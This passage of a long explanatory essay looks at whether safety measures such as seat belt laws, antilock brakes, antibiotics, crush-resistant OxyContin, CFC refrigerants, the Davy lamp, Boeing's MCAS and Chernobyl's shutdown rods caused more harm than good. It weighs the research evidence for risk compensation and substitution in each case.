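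When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer deaths inside cars and no apparent harm to people outside them. Their simplest comparison had seemed to support Peltzman, because states where more people wore belts had more deaths per mile both inside and outside cars. But people have more reason to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so the danger could be causing the belt use.

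They then looked only at changes in belt use that followed from the laws. The timing of a law depended mostly on politics, such as whether a governor had filled that year's agenda with gun control, and they found no sign that states passed laws in response to a trend in deaths. Measured this way, belts saved even more occupants and still had no clear effect on people outside the car, or on pedestrians alone. A smaller set of data on total accidents, from 17 states over six years, showed no clear rise either.

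Cohen and Einav think some earlier researchers found compensation because they had not accounted for dangerous roads. One of them, Garbacz, found almost no offset in 1985 but accepted the theory a few years later, after finding that higher belt use was associated with more deaths.

Primary seat belt laws were associated with about 5.9 percent fewer deaths inside cars, and secondary laws with about 4 percent fewer. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government claimed.

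### The results that point the other way

One of Cohen and Einav's results fits Peltzman's theory. When they related deaths directly to the laws and measured the change in percentages, primary laws were associated with about 9 percent more deaths outside the car. The increase disappeared when they measured the change in deaths per mile driven. They called the increase a puzzle and suspected something other than belts was responsible, but could not identify it.

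Suppose the 9 percent rise in deaths outside vehicles is real. In those years about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and 5,000 outside them. If every state had a primary law, a 5.9 percent fall in occupant deaths would save about 2,100 people a year, and the 9 percent rise would kill about 450 others. Reckless driving would cancel about a fifth of the gain. Pedestrians and cyclists would have good reason to complain, but total deaths would still fall substantially. Deaths outside vehicles would have to rise by around 40 percent to cancel the whole gain.

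Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study and extended it to 2019, adding 22 years in which 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary laws. They also used newer statistical methods, because the older ones can give wrong estimates when a law's effect varies between states or grows over time. Primary laws were again associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths inside cars. In one version of the analysis, the death rate was flat in the years before a primary law, fell by about 5 percent in the year the law took effect, and was almost 9 percent lower after four years or more. If drivers had gradually begun to take more risks as they got used to their belts, the benefit should have shrunk. Secondary laws had weaker effects, which in some versions the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

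None of the main estimates shows a clear change for people outside the car, but a few of the alternative estimates do. The puzzling 9 percent result reappears when the data cover only the original years, but it is not statistically significant when they extend to 2019. One version of the analysis links secondary laws to a rise of about 5 percent, but the evidence is weak.

The most awkward result comes from giving populous states more weight. In the data up to 1997, upgrading from a secondary to a primary law then goes with about 14 percent more deaths outside the car and almost no fall inside it. If this effect were real, upgrading would have backfired, but only five states and the District of Columbia had upgraded by then. With the data to 2019, the same calculation shows a clear fall in deaths inside cars and no clear rise outside. One of the newer methods still gives a rise outside, though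 it is slightly smaller than the estimated fall inside. Anyone who runs this many versions of the analysis should expect a few to show a rise by chance. Still, these results don't rule out that some drivers compensated for wearing a seat belt by driving less carefully.

### How much of the benefit went missing

Seat belt laws saved fewer people than expected. Laboratory research indicates that a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 40 to 50 percent. Before the laws, about 31 percent of people in the average state wore a belt. If a primary law raises that to 53 percent, belts cut the risk by 45 percent, and nobody drives differently, deaths inside cars should fall by about 11 percent. The actual fall was 5 to 9 percent, so the rebound was between a fifth and a little over half of the expected reduction.

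That range is best read as an upper limit on how much of the added safety drivers use up. People who buckle up because of a law are probably more careful than those who ignore it, so the laws would miss many of the people most likely to crash. The count of deaths also includes people in back seats, where many of the laws didn't apply. If drivers had used up half the added safety by driving faster, the pedestrian figures would probably have changed more than they did.

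Maheshri and Winston give more weight to behaviour. They point out that studies based on crash tests or police reports find that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states find a reduction of about 10 percent. Crash data leave out everyone who didn't crash, so they can't show whether belts make crashes more common, which is a good reason to prefer the state studies. But as they acknowledge, the two kinds of study measure different things. A law that persuades a fifth of the population to wear belts could not cut deaths by 45 percent, even if every belt worked perfectly and nobody drove any faster.

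### Brakes that work all the time

The evidence that drivers compensate is stronger for antilock brakes. These stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and the car often stops sooner on a wet road. They did well on test tracks, and one German analysis predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent.

In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without antilock brakes. Random assignment matters because cautious people may be more likely to buy cars with better brakes. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reports that the two groups crashed equally often, though in different ways. The researchers concluded that drivers with antilock brakes felt safer and compensated, for instance by paying less attention. The crashes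 the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so Evans thinks the brakes probably still reduced harm. People who cite the experiment often leave out this difference in severity.

Taxi drivers in Oslo may have used their better brakes to follow other cars more closely. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* found that taxis with antilock brakes left shorter gaps to the car in front than taxis without them. The taxis with antilock brakes did not go faster, though heavy traffic may have prevented them from doing so. The researchers saw this as a sign that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that make accidents less harmful. But the study did not assign drivers to taxis at random, so the difference could have come from the drivers rather than the brakes.

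Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of its models that had no antilock brakes in 1991 but came with them as standard in 1992. In data from five American states, the cars with antilock brakes had about 10 percent fewer crashes on wet roads, relative to dry ones, but were about 39 percent more likely to be in a rollover, relative to other crashes. On wet roads they were 32 percent less likely to hit the car in front but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind could happen without anyone driving worse, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to stop, and that driver may have ordinary brakes.

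Studies suggested that extra single-car crashes were cancelling out almost all of the benefit of antilock brakes, which worried NHTSA, the US road safety agency. One possible explanation was that drivers with antilock brakes were going faster, so the agency's researchers secretly observed drivers on the road to see whether those with the brakes drove differently. NHTSA also lent people cars fitted with recording equipment for two months, with the antilock brakes working in only one of those months. Neither study found clear evidence that drivers changed their behaviour. Another possible explanation is that a car with locked wheels slides straight ahead, whereas a panicking driver who can still steer may swerve off the road. In that case the brakes would be creating a new danger even without risk compensation.

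Over the long run, antilock brakes in the United States have had almost no net effect on fatal crashes, because cars with them hit fewer pedestrians but ran off the road more often. They have modestly reduced nonfatal crashes. These results are disappointing, but they don't show that antilock brakes increased harm overall.

### When drivers do compensate

People can only use up safety they know they have. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes encourage people to drive faster but shatterproof windscreens do not. Drivers feel the brakes at every junction, but a shatterproof windscreen looks like an ordinary one until something hits it.

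People know they are wearing a seat belt, but it does nothing noticeable on an ordinary trip, and after a few weeks most of them stop thinking about it. Taking it off can be more noticeable. Henderson recalls driving at 65 to 70 mph when his young daughter asked to unbuckle so she could reach a book in the back. He let her, but slowed to 55 and watched the road more carefully until she had finished. This was a pure case of risk compensation, and it happened because the family had discussed the danger.

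Drivers also need a reason to take more risks. Most commuters save only a minute or two by driving more aggressively, and a crash is still expensive, painful and frightening even if the belt keeps them alive. Taxi drivers can fit in more fares if they hurry. Racing drivers gain the most, because taking risks helps them win.

NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing series, began requiring drivers to wear a head and neck restraint in 2001. The Fraser Institute cites a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, which found that the restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries but that accidents per race increased. Sobel and Nesbit had already found in 2007 that NASCAR drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. These are probably the clearest cases of risk compensation among drivers, but the drivers still ended up much safer.

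Some ordinary drivers may speed a little more when their cars have safety systems. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) compared Israel's national records of car safety systems and speeding tickets over one year. Cars with the systems got more speeding tickets, but only among cars that also had parking tickets, which the researchers took as a sign that the owner tends to break rules. An average across all drivers could therefore hide a reckless minority. Alternatively, people who like to speed may buy newer cars, which come with more safety systems.

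Airbags don't fit this pattern well. Maheshri and Winston cite their earlier work with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving seemed to offset the benefits of both early airbags and antilock brakes, even though airbags are hidden until a crash and we would expect drivers to mostly ignore them. Early airbags were a selling point, and people who had just paid extra for one may have been unusually aware of it.

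Seat belts give most drivers little reason to take more risks, and the death counts are consistent with that. The harm that seat belts were predicted to cause mostly failed to appear, so they are a poor example of a safety invention that backfired.

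## Did antibiotics, tamper-resistant painkillers and non-toxic refrigerants do more harm than good?

If seat belts had made drivers reckless, the extra deaths would have shown up within a few years and on the same roads. Other safety inventions can cause harm decades later, harm people who never used them, or push users toward something worse. Critics have made versions of this charge against antibiotics, a painkiller that its maker redesigned to deter abuse, and the gases that made household refrigerators safe.

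### How antibiotics breed resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945, less than a year after the drug went on general sale in the United States. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little to kill the bacteria but enough to make them resistant. Mr X then infects his wife, who dies because the penicillin her doctors give her doesn't work.

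The bacterium in Fleming's example, which causes strep throat, still hasn't become resistant to penicillin, but others did almost at once. In one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that penicillin could not treat rose from 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948.

Resistance spreads by natural selection. An infection can contain billions of bacteria, and a few may have a mutation, or a gene acquired from other bacteria, that lets them survive the drug. Some, for example, make an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. The drug kills the rest, leaving the survivors more food and space, and their descendants inherit the resistance. The patient can then pass these bacteria to other people. The genes can also move into other species of bacteria, so resistance that begins in a harmless gut microbe can end up in a dangerous one. Even a full dose selects for resistant microbes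 in the gut, although Fleming blamed people who took too little. A patient who takes an antibiotic for a cold adds to the problem and gains nothing, because antibiotics don't affect the viruses that cause colds.

Patients suffer little of this harm themselves. They are more likely to carry resistant bacteria for some months after treatment, but most recover, and if a drug fails later, the person it fails to cure is usually someone else. A cautious doctor and a patient with a mild infection therefore have good reason to use an antibiotic even when waiting would be better for everyone else. Farmers have had even less reason to hold back. Many have fed antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster, which increased antibiotic use without making anyone safer.

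### What resistance costs and what the drugs save

The most thorough estimates of the damage come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset et al., 2024) estimated that 4.71 million people died in 2021 of infections that resisted at least one drug, and that 1.14 million of them would have lived if the drugs had worked. The second figure is the better measure of what resistance adds, because it excludes people who would have died anyway.

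The project forecasts that by 2050 the larger number will reach 8.2 million a year and the smaller one about 1.9 million. Many articles, including *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, instead give 10 million deaths a year. That number comes from a 2014 British government review, which also counted drug-resistant malaria and HIV. Part of the expected increase comes from ageing populations. *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*, a commentary on the estimates, notes that since 1990 deaths linked to resistance have fallen by more than half among children under five and risen by 80 percent among people over 70.

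Resistance is also becoming more common. In October 2025 the World Health Organization reported that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 were resistant to treatment. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance increased in more than 40 percent of the bacterium-drug combinations it tracks. Its sample probably makes resistance look somewhat more common than it is, because hospitals in poor countries often test only patients whose first treatment has failed.

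To know whether antibiotics backfired, we would have to compare today's world with one that never had them, and none of these numbers does that. The first widely used antibacterial drugs were the sulfa drugs, which arrived in the mid-1930s, a few years before penicillin. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010) measured their effect by comparing diseases they could treat with diseases they could not, such as tuberculosis. Between 1937 and 1943, sulfa drugs reduced American deaths from pregnancy and childbirth by 24 to 36 percent, from pneumonia by 17 to 32 percent, and from scarlet fever by 52 to 65 percent.

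Penicillin and its successors followed, and from 1937 to 1952 the American death rate from infectious disease fell from about 280 to about 75 per 100,000 people. Better living conditions explain some of that fall. Resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, or about 14 per 100,000 people worldwide. Even if the drugs caused only a quarter of the American fall, their benefit would still be much larger than that harm.

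The harm resistance can do is also limited, because an infection that no drug can treat is roughly as dangerous as it was in 1930. If every antibiotic stopped working tomorrow, patients would be about as badly off as they were then, but the drugs would still have saved enormous numbers of people over eighty years. The comparison is inexact because antibiotics can kill patients directly, for instance by letting *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, take over the gut. Surgeons and cancer doctors also now perform treatments that would be reckless without antibiotics, though they could stop. Resistance is reducing a very large benefit, and the loss could become terrible for people who need the drugs in 2050, but it has not come close to cancelling that benefit.

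### Penicillin and riskier sex

Penicillin also made sex safer, because it cured syphilis, which was killing thousands of Americans a year. *The Wages of Sin* (2013), by the economist Andrew Francis, examines whether people responded by taking more sexual risks. Syphilis deaths fell rapidly in the 1940s and early 1950s, and new cases reached a low in 1957. Francis had no surveys of sexual behaviour going back that far, so he inferred it from gonorrhoea cases, births outside marriage and births to teenagers. Most of these measures began to rise in the mid to late 1950s, just after syphilis had collapsed and before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960.

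The delay makes sense if people were responding to how much syphilis they saw around them rather than to news of a cure. But Francis's evidence is mostly about timing, and much else was changing in postwar America. Even if he is right about the cause, syphilis deaths stayed far below their old level, so riskier sex offset only part of the gain, and most of the people having it presumably wanted to.

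### A pill that was hard to crush

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that the American company Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill contained a large dose and released it over 12 hours. The original label presented this as a safety feature, stating that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug" (quoted in Zhang and Guth, 2021, *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*). But anyone who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading the public about the drug's risks and paid more than $600 million. Less than six months later, it asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to approve a pill that was harder to abuse.

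The reformulated OxyContin pill turned into a gummy substance instead of a powder when crushed. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) recount in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August 2010, without public notice, and began shipping only the new one four days later. People who took OxyContin as prescribed got the same pain relief from the new pill at the same price.

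Abuse of OxyContin fell, as Purdue had promised. In the government's national drug survey, the number of people who reported misusing it fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. *The effect of an abuse-deterrent opioid formulation (OxyContin) on opioid abuse-related outcomes* (2016), a ten-study review by a team that included Purdue employees, found that abuse recorded by poison centres fell 48 percent. But between 2010 and 2014, the American death rate from heroin more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after barely changing for a decade.

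Heroin is so much deadlier than painkillers that only a minority of users need to switch to it to cancel the benefit of tamper-resistant pills. Evans and his co-authors estimate that about 0.15 percent of recreational painkiller users die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of heroin users. At those rates, deaths rise if more than 30 of every 100 people who give up the pills take up heroin. In one survey of OxyContin users in treatment for addiction, about a third had replaced OxyContin with another drug, and around 70 percent of those had moved to heroin. But people in treatment are probably much more dependent than the average user, and very few recreational painkiller users ever try heroin.

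### Comparing one state with another

The new pill reached the whole country in the same month, so researchers could not compare states with and without it, as they had for seat belt laws. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by the share of residents who misused OxyContin each year before the new pill, which ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states like Rhode Island.

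Before OxyContin was made tamper-resistant in 2010, a state's heroin death rate was almost unrelated to its rate of OxyContin misuse. From 2011 the two were correlated, and by 2013 each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, so a wider crackdown on opioids is a less likely explanation.

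Alpert and her co-authors attribute as much as 80 percent of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill. Their model predicts that heroin deaths would have risen by 21 percent in a state where nobody had misused OxyContin, compared with the actual national increase of 101 percent. No such state existed, so the 80 percent is an extrapolation and is best read as an upper limit. They found no clear change in overdose deaths from all drugs combined. Their estimates pointed slightly upward, if anything, but were too imprecise to distinguish a small rise from a small fall.

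To find when the trend changed, Evans and his co-authors tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and chose the one where the trends before and after differed most. Jayachandran's team had used the same technique to study sulfa drugs. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. A crackdown on Florida's "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone who asked, came mostly in the second half of 2011. That was too late to explain why heroin deaths began to rise, though the crackdown may have pushed more people to heroin later.

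They summarised their results by saying that a heroin death had replaced every opioid death the new pill prevented, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They tested for a change in the trend of heroin and opioid deaths combined and did not find one, but that result is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. When they divided the states into four groups, combined deaths grew more slowly after 2010 in three of them. The exception was the group where people used a lot of oxycodone and heroin was already easy to get. So the new pill may well have saved lives in places where its users could not easily switch to heroin.

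### After 2013

*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that the gap in overdose deaths had kept growing. A state with one standard deviation more OxyContin misuse before 2010 had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 than it otherwise would have had, in a year when the national rate was about 22. The paper also found no sign that fewer people were becoming dependent, which was how people had hoped the new pill would do good in the long run. First-time admissions for heroin treatment had risen more in the states with more misuse before 2010.

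Most of the additional deaths involved fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times stronger than heroin. Dealers began mixing it into heroin around 2013 and later into cocaine. Powell and Pacula argue that OxyContin users who switched to heroin created a larger illegal market, and that suppliers then turned to fentanyl to meet the demand. If so, the new pill backfired, and many of the people harmed may never have taken OxyContin.

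This result is less certain than the earlier one about heroin. Fentanyl spread first in the eastern United States, partly because dealers there sold heroin as a white powder, which is easy to mix with other powders, whereas much western heroin was a sticky tar. If OxyContin misuse was also more common in the states where fentanyl arrived early, the new pill would be blamed for some deaths that were due to fentanyl's early arrival. Powell and Pacula partly address this by showing that misuse varied a great deal even between neighbouring states, but it is hard to attribute deaths to a change in a pill over a period as long as seven years.

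### Was it really OxyContin?

Zhang and Guth think the other researchers focused on the wrong drug. A court had forced the release of government records that tracked every pain pill sold in the United States, so they could separate sales of OxyContin from sales of generic oxycodone. OxyContin's share of oxycodone by weight fell from 68 percent in 2002 to 18 percent in 2006, after Purdue lost its patent, and the generic pills were still easy to crush. Zhang and Guth estimate that generic oxycodone made up for about 68 percent of the fall in OxyContin sales in cities where OxyContin misuse had been high.

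They found that heroin deaths rose most in cities with heavy exposure to generic oxycodone rather than OxyContin, and that the rise was not statistically significant until 2012. When they left generic pills out of their calculations, they got the same answer as the earlier studies. They conclude that the new pill had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths. One weakness is that the national survey asked about particular brands, so they had to estimate generic misuse from local sales and answers about Percocet, a related painkiller. Also, if generic pills were the main cause, it is hard to see why misuse of painkillers in general didn't predict heroin deaths in Alpert's analysis.

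*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) describes a shift between drugs that may partly explain the delay. Many OxyContin users seem to have switched first to Opana ER, another strong slow-release opioid, which they could still crush. Sales of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after August 2010. After the maker introduced a crush-resistant version in February 2012, a second wave of people moved to heroin. The paper estimates that without the switch to Opana ER, heroin deaths would have grown by up to a third less between 2009 and 2016.

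*The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (Wolff, Dowd and colleagues, 2020) poses another challenge. It used survey answers from people who had misused OxyContin and found no significant increase in heroin use after 2010. According to Chriss's *Did OxyContin's Reformulation Really Lead to More Heroin Use?*, these people even became less likely to start using heroin. But household surveys miss many people who are homeless or in jail, and can't include anyone who has already died of an overdose.

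Much of this dispute is about whether the new pill left the death toll unchanged or raised it. Even Zhang and Guth, who defend the pill most strongly against the charge that it caused the heroin epidemic, did not find that it saved lives. The Hospitalist (2020) reported that most members of an FDA advisory panel that reviewed the evidence in September 2020 thought the pill had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting but not opioid abuse or overdoses overall. A full offset is therefore the most likely result for the first few years. A backfire after 2013 is more likely than not, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence that seat belts or keyhole surgery backfired.

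The mechanism was substitution, not people taking more risks because the new pill made them feel safe. The change took away the dangerous pill that dependent people were using but left them dependent, and the substitutes came from generic manufacturers and drug dealers, whom Purdue did not control.

### The gas that made refrigerators safe

Early household refrigerators ran on toxic gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could kill people if they leaked. Methyl chloride was also flammable and hard to smell, and leaks of it killed about ten people in Chicago in 1928 and 1929. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley to find a safer refrigerant, and in 1928 his team settled on a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC. At a meeting of chemists in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of it and blew out a candle to show that it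 was neither very poisonous nor flammable.

CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and this stability turned out to be the problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

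Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the reaction, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over its station at Halley Bay had been falling sharply every spring.

Because CFCs were cheap and safe to breathe, manufacturers also used them in hairspray, deodorant and plastic foam. By the early 1970s, spray cans used more CFCs than refrigerators did. Most of this huge expansion in use had nothing to do with preventing poisonings.

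CFCs probably caused more deaths than they prevented. A team led by Harry Slaper estimated in *Nature* in 1996 that even with a rapid phase-out, skin cancer in the United States and north-west Europe would peak at almost 10 percent above its normal rate around 2060. Without any controls, the team estimated, rates could have quadrupled by 2100. Fatal leaks of the older, toxic refrigerants were rare by comparison, and engineers were already learning to seal refrigerators better. Cheap refrigeration also prevented food poisoning, but people could have had it without CFCs. Most new household refrigerators now run on isobutane, which is flammable, but they are safe because they contain very little of it and rarely leak.

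Governments prevented that by agreeing to phase out the gases. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a phase-out, which rich countries largely completed by 1996. This was easier than controlling antibiotics or opioids for several reasons. Molina and Rowland had explained the mechanism before the damage was obvious, and in 1987 research aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide where the ozone was missing. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had fought regulation for years but began to support limits in 1986, once they looked likely and it had replacements to develop and sell. People who used hairspray and refrigerators did not care which gas was inside, so they had no reason to turn to a black market as OxyContin users did.

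The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

Chlorine leaves the stratosphere slowly, so the ozone layer takes decades to recover. A UN scientific panel concluded in 2022 that ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol again to phase down hydrofluorocarbons.

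## When do safeguards and automatic monitors cause accidents?

CFCs worked well in the kitchen but damaged the stratosphere. Other safeguards cause accidents in the place they were meant to protect, either because they go wrong or because people behave differently around them. The miner's safety lamp caused accidents in both ways.

### The lamp that opened dangerous mines

In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys. The miners worked by candlelight, and coal gives off methane, which they called firedamp. Local campaigners later asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help. In late 1815 he found that fine wire gauze could contain an explosion, and he boasted that he could confine flame "like a bird in a cage" (quoted in James, 2015, *Safety Underground*). A cylinder of gauze around a flame lets light and air through, but the metal absorbs so much heat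 that gas burning inside doesn't ignite the gas outside.

The lamp came into general use in the gassy northern mines within a few years. John Buddle, the region's leading colliery manager, told a House of Lords committee in 1829 that he thought it had greatly reduced the kind of explosion it was designed to prevent (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*). But over 34 years, with the lamp in use for a little under half of them, "the loss of life has been nearly about the same". He explained that owners had used the lamp to open seams they "could not have possibly worked without it", and to reopen old pits.

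A parliamentary committee reported worse figures in 1835, counting 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of 20 percent. It too blamed larger output and gassier seams. This count is unreliable, though people who say the Davy lamp killed miners usually rely on it. The Victorian history *Coal Mines Inspection* notes that the committee admitted it had failed to get accurate numbers, and that many counties sent none. The same book says that coroners rarely held inquests on dead miners until about 1814, when campaigners pressed for them. Deaths after the lamp were therefore more likely to be recorded than deaths before it, which could account for the whole increase.

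The coal industry was also growing fast, and British output had already risen by half between 1800 and 1816. If output was 50 percent higher in the years after the lamp than in the years before, a 20 percent rise in deaths would mean that deaths per ton fell by a fifth. James reports a much bigger improvement in the north-east, where deaths per million tons rose steeply until 1815 and then fell just as steeply.

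The lamp is therefore good evidence that making a thing safer can expand its use, but weak evidence that this can increase harm overall. Buddle's testimony suggests that the extra mining cancelled out the lamp's safety benefit. Even that may overstate the harm the lamp caused, because steam engines and growing cities would have increased the demand for coal anyway, and before 1815 owners were already sending men into gassy seams with worse lights. The miners still had a grievance, because the owners got the new coal while the miners took the risk and often had to buy their own lamps.

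The lamp could also fail, since a single broken wire in the gauze or a strong draught was enough to let the flame out. When the 1835 committee had every known lamp tested in a London laboratory, gas exploded inside all but one. Davy had known of some of the dangers, and the committee regretted that he had warned only his friends. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* instead blamed the miners' "ignorance" and carelessness.

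In 1852 another committee complained that confidence in the lamp had also led owners to neglect ventilation. When owners did install powerful fans, the moving air blew out the old lamps. Murray and Silvestre write in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that a miner then had to walk as far as three miles to a lamp shop or relight his lamp where he stood, possibly in gas. Engineers solved this with lamps that stayed lit in a breeze. Between 1850 and 1900 the risk of a fatal accident fell by 50 to 75 percent in the main European coal countries except Prussia, and Murray and Silvestre attribute much of the decline to better lamps, fans and explosives.

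### One faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had a safeguard that, unlike a Davy lamp, could take control by moving the aircraft's tail. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. AVweb's *Review Panel* explains that Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down, so that the controls would feel as they had on older models. MCAS also helped the plane meet the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) rules for safe handling near a stall, when a wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift.

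On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes and happened in nearly the same way. A sensor on one side of the nose wrongly indicated that the plane was pointing too steeply upward. MCAS used only that sensor, although the plane had a second one on the other side, and tilted the tail to push the nose down. When the pilots used their switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and a few seconds later pushed it down again. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than twenty times.

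The pilots were the backup for MCAS, but Boeing had not told them it existed. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* says Indonesia's investigators found no mention of it in the flight manual or the crew's training. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, as Fortune (2020) reported from a congressional investigation. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power over the tail, but not all the engineers who assessed the danger knew this. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, according to Roll Call (2020).

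The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The Indonesian report listed a wider set of nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, quotes an investigator who said that the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent. According to FlightGlobal, an international panel found that regulators had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its effects "difficult to recognise".

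Of the safeguards in this section, MCAS most clearly backfired. It is not known to have prevented any crash. Patrick Ky, then head of Europe's aviation regulator, said in 2021 that flight tests had shown the 737 MAX was stable even without it. Regulators could still keep MCAS because the danger came from design flaws that could be fixed. The FAA's 2020 review identified three separate problems: MCAS relied on a single sensor, could issue repeated commands and had too much control over the tail. The new version compares two sensors, activates only once per event and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it.

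### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986 began with a test of a safety provision. A nuclear reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water through its core, even after it shuts down. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would take about a minute to start up. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could power the pumps in the meantime as it slowed down. Earlier tests had failed, and the plant had operated for years without an answer.

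The electricity grid's controllers asked for a delay of about ten hours, so the test fell to a night shift that had not expected to run it. The reactor's power then fell far below the planned level. To raise it, the operators pulled out almost all of the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the nuclear reaction. They got the power up to only about a quarter of the planned level and went ahead anyway. In this state the reactor was unstable, because the reaction in this type of reactor speeds up when the cooling water turns to steam.

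At the end of the test, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, which drove all the rods back in. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. As the rods moved down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so for the first few seconds the shutdown system sped up the reaction there. Power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation, and other estimates are higher.

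The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers at first blamed mainly the operators. In 1992 they put much more weight on the reactor's design and the Soviet Union's poor safety culture. They also reported that engineers at a similar plant in Lithuania had noticed the effect of the rods in 1983, and that the designers had told other plants and promised changes but had not made them. The shutdown system worked under ordinary conditions but failed when most of the rods were out, which was when the operators needed it most. The reactors would have been far more dangerous without any shutdown system, so the lesson is about this design rather than shutdown systems in general.

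### Perrow's case against adding more

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought accidents like these would keep happening however hard people tried to prevent them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that complexity and tight coupling make a system dangerous. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely destroys the others.

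Adding a safeguard to a system creates new connections between its parts, and some of these may cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, the designers added zirconium plates to the bottom of the vessel late in the project, as an extra precaution in case the fuel melted. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt, though nobody was hurt.

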